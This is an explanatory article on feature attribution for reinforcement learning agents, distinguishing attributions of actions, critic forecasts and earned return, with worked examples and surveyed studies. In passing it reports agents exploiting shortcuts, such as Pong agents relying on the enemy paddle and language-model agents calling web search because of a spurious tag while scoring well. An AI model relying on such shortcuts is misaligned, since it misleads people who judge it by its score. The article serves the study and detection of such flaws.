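# Attributing a reinforcement learning agent's reward and return to the features it observes

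## Agents, returns and feature attribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent receives some information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, steer simulated cars, control nuclear fusion reactors and decide when a language model should run a web search. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and people can learn almost nothing about why it acts as it does by reading its weights.

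Feature attribution scores each part of an agent's input by how much it contributed to some quantity. The choice of quantity matters because a patch of pixels can have a large effect on a driving agent's next turn of the wheel but hardly any on whether the car reaches its destination.

### The loop and the return

An agent's environment is everything outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, defines this as anything the agent cannot change at will. For an agent that drives a car in a simulator, the environment therefore includes the car's motors as well as the road and the traffic. It also includes the rule that computes the reward, even if the agent knows that rule.

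The state is the situation the environment is in. The agent receives an observation, perhaps a camera image and a speed reading, which can leave out much of the state. For example, a parked van may hide a cyclist. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the example of a maze where the same picture of a door could come from many different places, each of which may require a different action. A common workaround is to give the agent the last few frames instead of one. A feature is one part of the observation, such as the speed reading or a region of the image. Many papers call these "state features", on the assumption that the observation shows the whole state.

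The agent's policy is the rule that turns the observation into an action, or into probabilities of actions. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number, and the loop repeats. An episode, such as a trip or a game, is the sequence of these steps from a starting state to an end.

Reward rates one step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

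Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to get the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the driving never ends. For example, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

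Suppose the camera shows an oncoming car that has drifted into the agent's lane. The agent can swerve, which costs a little now because it leaves the middle of the lane, or it can keep straight. With invented rewards over three steps and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| What happens | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Return G₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent swerves | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 + 1.80 + 1.62 = 2.42 |
| It keeps straight and the other car turns off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 1.80 + 1.62 = 5.42 |
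| It keeps straight and the cars collide | 2 | 2 | −10 | 2 + 1.80 − 8.10 = −4.30 |

One can also compute the return backwards, since Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. For the swerve, G₂ = 2, then G₁ = 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, then G₀ = −1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 2.42. Keeping straight earns more on the first step in every case, and the penalty for a collision comes two steps later.

A value function averages the returns of individual runs. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the other car turns off half the time, Q(s, straight) is ½ × 5.42 + ½ × (−4.30) = 0.56, compared with 2.42 for swerving. A policy that swerves with probability 0.9 gives V(s) = 0.9 × 2.42 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 2.23.

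Nobody hands the agent that ½. The environment's probabilities are usually unknown, so many training methods have the agent learn an estimate of the value function, the critic, alongside the policy. After each step the critic shifts its forecast towards the reward just received plus its own discounted forecast for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and η is a small step size. Say the critic forecasts 4.0 at the moment the oncoming car appears. The agent swerves, receives −1, and the critic rates the next state at 3.8. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 2.42, and with η = 0.1 the forecast drops from 4.0 to 3.84. That is an improvement, though still far from 2.23, and the target itself leaned on another forecast that could have been wrong.

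### Scoring the features

Feature attribution was first developed for ordinary prediction models. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that distributes the credit or blame for a single prediction. When the input is an image, people usually draw these numbers as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

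Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to each feature to measure how fast the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Removal methods blur, black out or replace a feature and record how far the output moves. Mask methods train a second network to hide as much of the input as possible while keeping the output the same, and treat whatever remains visible as important. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a feature's contribution over every possible order of revealing the features.

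Most of these methods need a baseline to compare the observed features with. A speed reading of 60 may get a high score when compared with a stationary car and a score near zero when compared with an average speed of 58. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such choices. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because explanations disagree this much, anyone who wants to act on a saliency map needs some way to check it.

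### Faithful and plausible

Attributions are usually checked for faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour on a particular input. Measuring it requires choosing a quantity and observing how it responds when features of the input are withheld or changed. An attribution is faithful when its scores agree with that response.

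DeYoung and colleagues developed two measures of faithfulness for text classifiers. Sufficiency is the drop in the output when the model gets only the features marked as important, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model gets everything except those features, so a large drop is good. Suppose the driving agent swerves with probability 0.9, and an attribution marks only the oncoming car. If the probability is 0.85 when the agent sees only that car, sufficiency is 0.05. If it is 0.2 when that car is deleted, comprehensiveness is 0.7. The attribution scores well on both measures as an explanation of the swerve, but they don't test whether it is also faithful to the return. Testing that would require letting the car drive on and adding up the rewards.

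Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also conflict, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The tests can disagree when two features carry the same information and the agent can use either one. Keeping one of them preserves the output completely, so that feature is all that matters by the sufficiency test, but deleting it changes nothing, so it is irrelevant by the comprehensiveness test.

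Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the two, taking both definitions from earlier work. Its example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that persuades the judge without reflecting how the model reached its prediction may be the worst case. Sarpong and Commey point out that scoring saliency maps against boxes people drew around the "right" objects does not establish faithfulness, because a map can match the boxes perfectly while the model relies on something outside them.

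In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that played the simple Atari game Pong well. Saliency maps for the neural-network agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But the enemy paddle follows the ball, and their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers hid the enemy paddle but left it playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

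An invisible opponent is unlike anything in the agents' training, so some of the collapse could come from the unfamiliar input alone. Two further results make it less likely that this explains the whole collapse. The same group built agents that use a decision tree to choose actions from a readable list of objects, and the tree showed that one such agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. An agent retrained with the enemy removed from the list could play both versions of the game, so the ball provides enough information to play.

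The saliency maps marked both the enemy paddle and the ball, and a viewer who knows Pong supplies the rest of the explanation. The maps did not show how much the score depended on each object.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

When an image classifier labels a picture "cat", an attribution method has one output to explain, the score for "cat", which it divides among the input features. For the driving agent, the method could explain the action (swerve, with probability 0.9), the critic's forecast of the return (4.0) or the return the agent goes on to earn (2.42). A feature can matter to any one of these without mattering to the others.

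Of an agent's action, its forecast of return and the reward it receives, the reward is the hardest to attribute to observed features. The action and the forecast come from networks that the researcher can differentiate, but the reward comes from the environment after the agent acts. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the environment as a black box whose reward function is unknown and not differentiable, so gradients can't be traced from the reward back to the features. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that a method which only reproduces the agent's actions explains the neural network but explains little about the reward-driven agent. Attribution is also difficult because actions have effects over time. A swerve, for example, changes what the camera shows next and therefore every later action.

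Most of the literature explains an agent's behaviour, which is easier to explain than its reward or return. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the policy as a whole, a sequence of interactions or a single action. The survey has no separate category at that level for the reward earned. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, reviewed earlier uses of Shapley values on agents and concluded that none of them explained outcomes.

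A feature can strongly affect an agent's actions while having little effect on its reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which do not. In one training run, they added an irrelevant tag, made to look like a web-index reference, to every factual question. When they then added the tag to grade-school mathematics problems, the trained agent called the search tool on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy, which earned reward in training, was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. The tag would therefore rank near the top in an attribution of the agent's action but receive almost no credit in an attribution of its reward.

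A different cue showed the reverse pattern, with a smaller effect on search calls than on accuracy. When the agent had been trained with an instruction to write the final answer between answer markers, that instruction raised search calls on the grade-school problems by only 9.5 percentage points but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. The extra searches may not have caused this drop, because the instruction also constrains how the agent writes its answer. In neither case could one have inferred the effect on reward from the effect on the action.

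### What people want the explanations for

The most common reason to attribute reward and return to features is to find agents that rely on the wrong cue. The Pong agent and the language model that searched too often both scored well on the metric their designers tracked. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes the Pong shortcut as undetectable, since an agent that uses it reaches the maximum score. The fix can be simple once someone finds the cue. Deleting the enemy from the object list fixed the Pong agent, and a penalty for needless tool calls cut the language model's unnecessary searches to about zero.

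People also want to predict failure in new conditions. Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on 17 Atari games and about 30 altered versions, most of them made easier. In one, the cars stand still on a road the player must cross. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score across the set, while people in a companion study of 15 games adapted far better. The size of the loss varied, and one type of agent, IMPALA, still averaged above expert human level on the altered games. The tests used only games, altered by researchers looking for weaknesses, so the size of the drops doesn't show how often a deployed agent would fail. The researchers also doubt that saliency maps could have given advance notice, and think only altering the environment exposes the shortcuts agents learn.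 Attribution methods that track the return are closer to such a test, because they measure what the agent earns when part of its input is missing.

The last reason is to help decide whether to deploy an agent at all. Beechey and colleagues ask whether a human operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. Their own demonstrations are only small illustrative examples. An explanation of the agent's actions could show the operator which sensor reading changed a control setting, but before handing over the reactor, the operator would also want to know which reading, if it failed, would reduce the agent's return the most.

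## Choosing what to explain: the action, the forecast or the return earned

The reactor operator would need one attribution for the agent's action and another for its return. Before choosing a method, anyone who computes an attribution has to decide whether to explain the action, the return or the agent's forecast of its return.

Beechey and colleagues call the three targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the action the agent takes, or the probability it gives that action. An outcome is a measurable consequence of acting, and they use the expected return as theirs. A prediction is an estimate of that outcome, made by the agent's critic or by an onlooker, who may use information the agent ignores. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), on faster computation, uses the same division.

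Outcomes and predictions are easy to confuse because both concern the return. Explaining an outcome involves hiding a feature from the agent, letting it act on the remaining features and adding up the rewards. To explain a prediction, the feature is hidden only from the forecaster, so the agent's behaviour does not change.

Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs through two junctions. The first sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and arriving pays 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally short route. At the second, a wrong turn leaves the map and ends the trip. Now suppose fog hides one of the signs, and the vehicle turns either way with equal probability:

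| Hidden sign | Probability of the usual turn | Return earned | Forecast of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 1 → 0.5 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 8.5 |
| Second junction | 1 → 0.5 | 9 → 4 | 9 → 8.5 |

The 4 is the average of 9 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. The 8.5 is the average of 8 and 9, because a forecaster who can't read the sign doesn't know which junction the vehicle has reached. The first sign fully determines the turn but adds nothing to the return. The second sign adds 5 points to the return but changes the forecast by only half a point.

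A feature can help the return while lowering the forecast. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the code has two letters, each A or B, and a wrong guess gives a reward of −1. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue gets a large positive score for the action and for the return because it narrows the choice. It gets a large negative score for the forecast because the expected return with two codes left is −0.5, whereas a clue of zero would have left only BB and a return of 0.

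### Different actions, same reward

Yang and colleagues, who proposed matching rewards instead of actions, illustrate the difference with a drawing of a car steering left to avoid an oncoming car. Steering by 0.12 and steering by 0.15 both prevent the collision and earn the same reward. A method that must reproduce the exact action has to keep any features that determine the 0.03 difference, as well as the oncoming car. Yang and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

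Action matching could allow some tolerance, but the right tolerance depends on the reward. A difference of 0.03 doesn't matter on an open road, but next to a parked lorry it could determine whether the car gets past without hitting it. The example also assumes that the reward depends only on avoiding the other car. If the reward also penalizes leaving the middle of the lane, 0.15 earns slightly less than 0.12, and a reward-matching method has to keep some of the detail that action matching keeps.

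The other drawing shows two agents that see the same picture of several balls and both move right. The first has to catch balls and earns a positive reward for the move, while the second has to avoid them and earns a negative one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first agent may be going for the middle ball and the second may be trying to escape the left one. They argue that action matching would mark the same features for both agents because they take the same action.

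Action matching can distinguish two agents that choose the same action if they are separate networks. It runs each network on a masked picture and compares the result with the original action. If the mask hides the middle ball, an agent that was moving right to chase it will probably stop, while an agent that was moving right to flee the left ball will carry on, so the two masks would differ. The masks are bound to be identical only if one network plays both games. Identical masks are then correct, because a fixed network computes the same thing whatever reward its moves earn.

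The attribution of the reward does change between the games. Suppose the network moves right and touches the middle ball when that ball is in the picture, but stays put and scores 0 when it isn't. Touching the ball scores +1 in the catching game and −1 in the avoiding game, so the ball gets a credit of +1 in one game and −1 in the other, although the network's weights are the same. A reward attribution therefore describes a network together with its task. It is useful for deciding whether to use the agent for that task, but it is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

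The same gap between actions and return appears in a lunar-lander simulator. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained agents and then fitted simple models to copy their actions. For one lander agent, a decision tree matched the agent's action in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, yet the tree earned only 46% of the agent's return and the logistic regression earned 198%. Both copies received the full input, so this was not a test of feature attributions, but it shows that a high rate of matching actions is a poor guide to return, presumably because a few errors at bad moments lower return more than many harmless ones.

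### An accurate forecast can miss what the return depends on

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that attribution scores for the critic don't measure performance, so they don't explain the return. The critic is still convenient to explain, since any attribution method for ordinary prediction models works on it.

Their clearest case is Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays X, and both it and its opponent play perfectly, so every game is a draw. A draw earns 0 and a loss earns −1, so every position the agent reaches is worth 0. In the position they examine, the opponent has two marks on the board and will win unless the agent takes the bottom-centre square. The true value function gives 0 whichever squares are known, so every square gets an attribution of 0. Yet an agent that can't see the opponent's two marks has no reason to block, and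 it loses unless it happens to pick the right square. When the researchers attributed the return earned instead, those two marks got the highest scores.

A learned critic is rarely this exact. It might output 0.02 for one position and −0.03 for another, and an attribution method would then divide these estimation errors among the features.

A feature can also get credit for the forecast when it affects neither the action nor the return. In one of their small grids, the best move is always north. The squares in the starting row are worth 8 and those in the next row 9. Without any coordinates the forecast is 8.5, and learning that the agent is in the starting row lowers it to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets −0.5. But the agent goes north and earns 8 with or without that coordinate, so the coordinate contributes 0 to the return.

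In general, hiding a feature from the forecaster leaves the policy unchanged, so the calculation never includes the different actions the agent would take without that feature. Beechey and colleagues conclude that Shapley values of a value function do not meaningfully relate to performance. Forecast and return attributions can still agree sometimes. For the last move of the Mastermind game, explanations of the action, the forecast and the return all credit the same clues. But in a randomly built grid of 80 states, forecast and return attributions differed persistently, and one cannot tell from the forecast attributions alone where they can replace return attributions.

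Shapley values of the policy do explain decisions, but they don't measure performance either, because an attribution of one action's probability leaves out what the agent would do instead. In one square of another grid, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of north, the best move, more than the vertical one does. But knowing the horizontal coordinate also makes east, the worst move, more likely, so the two coordinates contribute equally to the return.

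Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that a feature's Shapley value for the return can be zero even when the feature is central to how the environment works, if knowing it doesn't help the agent decide. For example, a headwind may slow every trip, but if the best route is the same in any wind, the agent earns the same return without its wind reading. An accurate forecast of that return would still depend heavily on the wind. Return attributions measure how much observing a feature helps the agent, which can differ greatly from how much the feature affects the result.

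### What earlier studies explained

Researchers often compute Shapley values for agents with SHAP, a Python package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 for explaining prediction models. SHAP attributes whichever numerical output the user chooses, so that choice determines what the Shapley values explain.

Beechey and colleagues sort twelve earlier studies by what they explain. Three, from 2020 and 2021, explained the forecast by analysing the value function. Seven, from 2020 to 2022, explained the action that the policy outputs, in applications such as drone path planning, automatic docking and moving a lever with a robot. Rizzo and colleagues (2019) explained the probabilities of actions in work on traffic signals. Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) trained both a policy and a value function to work with hidden features. None explained the return earned. Saulières likewise describes SHAP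 as a way to find each feature's effect on the policy, usually over all the states of one or more episodes.

Explaining the chosen action with SHAP goes wrong when the actions are separate options with arbitrary numbers, because SHAP averages the output over the values a hidden feature could have had. If 0 means left, 1 straight on and 2 right, a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time has an average of 1, or straight on, which it never chooses. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by attributing the probability of each action. Qian and colleagues had a similar problem in the Atari game RoadRunner, which has 18 actions. Their linear copies treated the action numbers as a continuous scale and earned almost none of the original agents' return.

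Recent work still mostly explains the policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) treats the policy's output as the total that the features produce together. Two studies with more instructive results, one of a factory controller and one of Atari agents, do the same.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run the compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. The agent observes the air pressure, a short forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. They applied SHAP to the sum of the agent's control outputs in 120 test states. Pressure ranked first in every configuration, and the nearest demand forecast usually came second.

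On a representative day of factory data, the agent used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. That figure comes from comparing the two controllers, not from SHAP, so the SHAP ranking doesn't show that the pressure reading accounts for most of the saving. Testing that would require running the agent in a simulator without the reading and comparing energy use. Summing the compressors' actions also hides some decisions that affect cost. If a demand forecast makes the agent shift load from one compressor to another, the two changes cancel in the sum and SHAP gives the forecast no credit, even though the reward depends on how much power each compressor uses and how often the fixed-speed machine switches on and off.

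Bezold and colleagues also applied SHAP to an agent after only five rounds of training. The level of one compressor now ranked first, ahead of pressure. They suggest that this ranking may reflect noise or the network's random starting weights, and conclude that explanations are informative only once an agent is reasonably competent. I think the ranking could instead be an accurate account of a bad policy.

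 Nothing in an attribution of the actions would reveal that the actions were poor.

Qian and colleagues reduced each Atari observation to 16 numbers and measured how much each number affected the policy's decisions. In MsPacman and RoadRunner, the agents trained with the A2C algorithm took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 states in one game and 278,159 in the other). The features' SHAP values were close to zero, which is correct because there were no differences in action to explain. Attributions of the return would also be zero, because hiding a feature can't change the agent's actions. Attributions of the forecast would probably be nonzero, because the reward the agent can expect still depends on where the ghosts are in MsPacman, for example. Near-zero scores for every feature are therefore a reason to check the recorded actions before concluding anything about the features.

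A method's name can also obscure its target. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, describe their method as reward attribution, but it explains a forecast. It fits a simple value function to the estimates of an agent in training. In the linear version this is

V̂(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and each weight w serves as the importance of its feature x. The method then adds γV̂(x′) − V̂(x) to the reward at each step, where x′ is the next state's features. This bonus speeds the agent towards states with a high forecast without changing which policy is best. Training and fitting alternate.

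Kim and colleagues tested it on Taxi-v3, a grid in which a taxi collects a passenger and drops them off. Of the 19 features, "passenger in taxi" had the highest weight, averaged over 10 runs. Training succeeded in all 10 runs with the linear version, 9 of 10 with a version that includes pairs of features, and 8 of 10 with DQN, the standard algorithm they started from. This is only weak evidence that the linear version trains more reliably than DQN, because if the two were equally reliable, both failures would still be DQN's about 24% of the time.

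The high weight means a taxi with its passenger aboard has better prospects than one without. It doesn't measure how much return the agent would lose if it couldn't tell whether the passenger was aboard.

### Which question calls for which target

| Question | What to attribute | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent swerve just now? | The action | How its probability changes when the agent lacks the feature |
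| Why does the critic expect a poor result? | The forecast | How the estimate changes when the critic lacks the feature |
| Which sensor failure would cost the most? | The return earned | The rewards the agent collects when it acts without the feature |
| Does a high score depend on the wrong cue? | The return earned | The same, with the suspect cue hidden |
| Why does the agent keep braking near cyclists? | A pattern of actions | How the pattern's strength changes when the agent lacks the feature |

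Of these targets, only the return requires the environment or a good simulator. For the others, the networks and some recorded observations are enough.

The braking question comes from Rachum and colleagues. They combined three surveys and counted 192 papers that explain whole policies, 105 that explain single actions and 11 that explain single episodes. They found no method for explaining a pattern that a user specifies. Their example is a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice may be fine by itself, so only the frequency needs explaining. They propose, but have not yet tried, expressing the pattern as a number, such as the average probability of certain actions in certain situations, and using that number instead of the return in a Shapley calculation.

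A pattern of actions can be a better target for attribution than the return, even when the return is available. In one highway simulator, an agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping right. Later it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties for crashing. Attributing its return would credit the features that help it drive fast, even where they also lead to crashes. An operator who wants to understand the crashes should instead attribute the actions that cause them.

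## Using gradients, and why they stop at the action

A gradient is the fastest way to attribute an action or a forecast to the observed features, and computing it takes about as long as one training step. The calculation stops at the action because the environment turns the action into a reward, and the network contains no formula for the environment.

### From an output back to the pixels

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, so the chain rule gives the derivative of any output with respect to any input. Training uses this rule to find how the error changes with each weight. To make a saliency map, one continues the calculation back to the pixels:

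1. Feed the observation to the network.
2. Pick one output, such as the score of the chosen action or the critic's forecast.
3. Compute the derivative of that output with respect to every pixel.
4. Take the absolute values and draw them as a heat map.

Atari agents usually receive four grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so there are 28,224 derivatives, one for each pixel. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critical study of saliency maps for agents, calls the method Jacobian saliency, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

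Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought the method to reinforcement learning. Their network has separate outputs for the value of the state, V(s), and for the advantage of each action, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. They mapped the gradients of both outputs in the racing game Enduro, and the two maps differed. The gradients of the value were large along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The gradients of the advantage were small on an empty road and large when a car was directly ahead.

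A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the resulting problem, called saturation, with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

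Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the observed input x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, so x gets credit for the whole change in the output. The scores of all features always add up to F(x) − F(x′), but computing them takes 20 to 300 runs of the network instead of one.

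The baseline is harder to choose for an agent than for a classifier. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, that the model scores near zero. A policy has no such input, because its action probabilities add up to 1 even when the screen is black.

Grad-CAM gives a coarser but smoother map. It uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer, which are small images that show where the layer detected each kind of pattern. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the chosen output over that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the observation. Saulières notes that the method requires no retraining. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) used Grad-CAM to draw a separate map for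 each of an agent's actions.

### What researchers have learned from such maps

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared six gradient methods on agents that played Breakout and Seaquest, and judged the maps by eye. Plain gradients were too noisy to be much use for debugging. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each layer on the way back to the pixels, produced the steadiest maps.

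The maps were most useful for finding programming mistakes. One Seaquest agent scored more than 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network, so its score gave no sign of a fault. When the researchers mapped its value output, the gradients were strong but chaotic, which led them to two wiring errors in that part of the network. Grad-CAM and a variant of it also gave early signs that an agent was learning. The variant produced readable maps after 325 episodes, whereas the rewards showed progress only after about 1,500.

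The maps were much less useful for explaining decisions. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish that the submarine was about to shoot or avoid, but found no visible link between the highlighted objects and the chosen action. They point out that an agent can recognise the oxygen gauge without having learned what to do when oxygen runs low.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) relies less on plain gradients. It mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's value among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total the same. It then adds up the relevance of all the pixels in each object. The study uses gradients, a smoothed version of gradients and a removal method as checks. In the group's own versions of Pong, all three checks put more than 60%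 of their relevance on the background.

In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the bricks' colour was changed, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score during much of training, while the others played as before. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. The relevance scores helped identify which object to alter, but the evidence about reward came from having the agents play the altered game.

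Relevance did not match reward in a version of Pong with a second ball that never earned or lost points. The map still assigned relevance to the second ball, and when the agents could reach only one ball in a test, they sometimes went for the second one. The map correctly showed that the ball influenced their behaviour, but it did not show that the ball was worthless.

Yang and colleagues tested gradients against the return more directly, by showing agents only the pixels a method had marked. In Enduro, an agent shown only a gradient map's pixels earned an average return of 820, compared with 1,741 for a removal method and about 2,800 for two methods that train a mask. Gradient maps also came last in Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient maps, which were not designed as masks and make ragged ones because the gradients are scattered.

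### Where the chain rule breaks

To attribute a reward r to an observed feature xᵢ, one would like to multiply two derivatives:

dr/dxᵢ = dr/da × da/dxᵢ

For an agent that steers by a continuous amount a, the gradient of reward r with respect to feature xᵢ, through the action, is (dr/da)(da/dxᵢ). Differentiating the policy network gives da/dxᵢ, but dr/da depends on the environment's reward function, which is usually unknown.

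Access to the simulator's code would often not help, because rewards tend to jump. Suppose the car needs to steer by at least 0.10 to clear a parked lorry, and the reward is 2 if it does and −10 if it doesn't. The agent steers by 0.12. A slightly different angle earns the same reward, so dr/da is 0 and every feature gets a score of 0. But if removing a feature would reduce the steering to 0.08, the reward would fall by 12. The derivative doesn't measure this drop, because it is 0 on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it.

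When actions are discrete, such as left and right, dr/da doesn't exist because the action can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Differentiating the whole return would also require differentiating through the environment at every step.

### Why differentiating the critic is no repair

The critic is differentiable, so it looks like a way to complete the chain. But its derivative answers a different question.

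The vehicle that follows road signs earns 8 from the 10-mile sign and 9 from the 2-mile sign. A critic can learn to forecast the return from only the distance on the sign. If someone repaints the 10 as a 2, the forecast rises from 8 to 9, but the vehicle still earns 8 because it follows the arrow to a destination that is as far away as before.

Observations were always accurate during training, so the critic's output responds to a changed feature as if the state itself had changed. Its gradient therefore estimates how much better or worse off the agent would be in a slightly different state. Attributing the return the agent earns requires keeping the state fixed and changing only what the agent observes.

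### The gradient that is wanted

Research on attacks against agents already uses this separation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall. The error changes the car's observation and therefore its action, but not the position of the wall. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses the same set-up, in which the agent chooses its action from the altered observation, while the true state determines the reward and what happens next.

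Let s be the true state and x the observation. If the observation is altered for one step only, the expected return is

J(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) Q(s,a)

where π(a|x) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees x. With s fixed, only the probabilities depend on x, so

∂J/∂xᵢ = Σₐ Q(s,a) × ∂π(a|x)/∂xᵢ

This return gradient contains no derivative of the reward or of the environment. The environment enters only through Q(s,a), which is one number for each action, so it doesn't matter whether the reward jumps. The probability that the agent ends up on either side of the jump changes smoothly.

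The formula also shows the problem with differentiating the critic. If the critic is exact and the observation shows the whole state, then V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), and changing a feature changes both π and Q. The derivative of V with respect to sᵢ is therefore the return gradient plus Σₐ π(a|s) × ∂Q(s,a)/∂sᵢ. This extra sum is the effect of being in a different state, and it can be far larger than the return gradient.

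For a worked case, suppose the vehicle gets two readings from a sign, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. It takes the usual turn with probability

π = 1/(1 + e^−(2x₁ + x₂))

In the exponent, 2x₁ + x₂ = 3, so π = 0.953. The slope of the curve at this point is π(1 − π) = 0.045, so the action gradients are 2 × 0.045 = 0.090 for x₁ and 0.045 for x₂. The other turn has probability 1 − π, so its gradients have the same size and opposite sign. With two actions, the return gradient is therefore the action gradient times the difference between the actions' values.

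At the first junction both turns are worth 8, and the difference is 0. At the second, the usual turn is worth 9 and the wrong one −1, a difference of 10:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Action gradient, at either junction | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Return gradient, first junction | 0 | 0 |
| Return gradient, second junction | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Return lost if the reading is set to 0, second junction | 2.2 | 0.72 |
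| Integrated gradient of the return, second junction | 3.0 | 1.5 |

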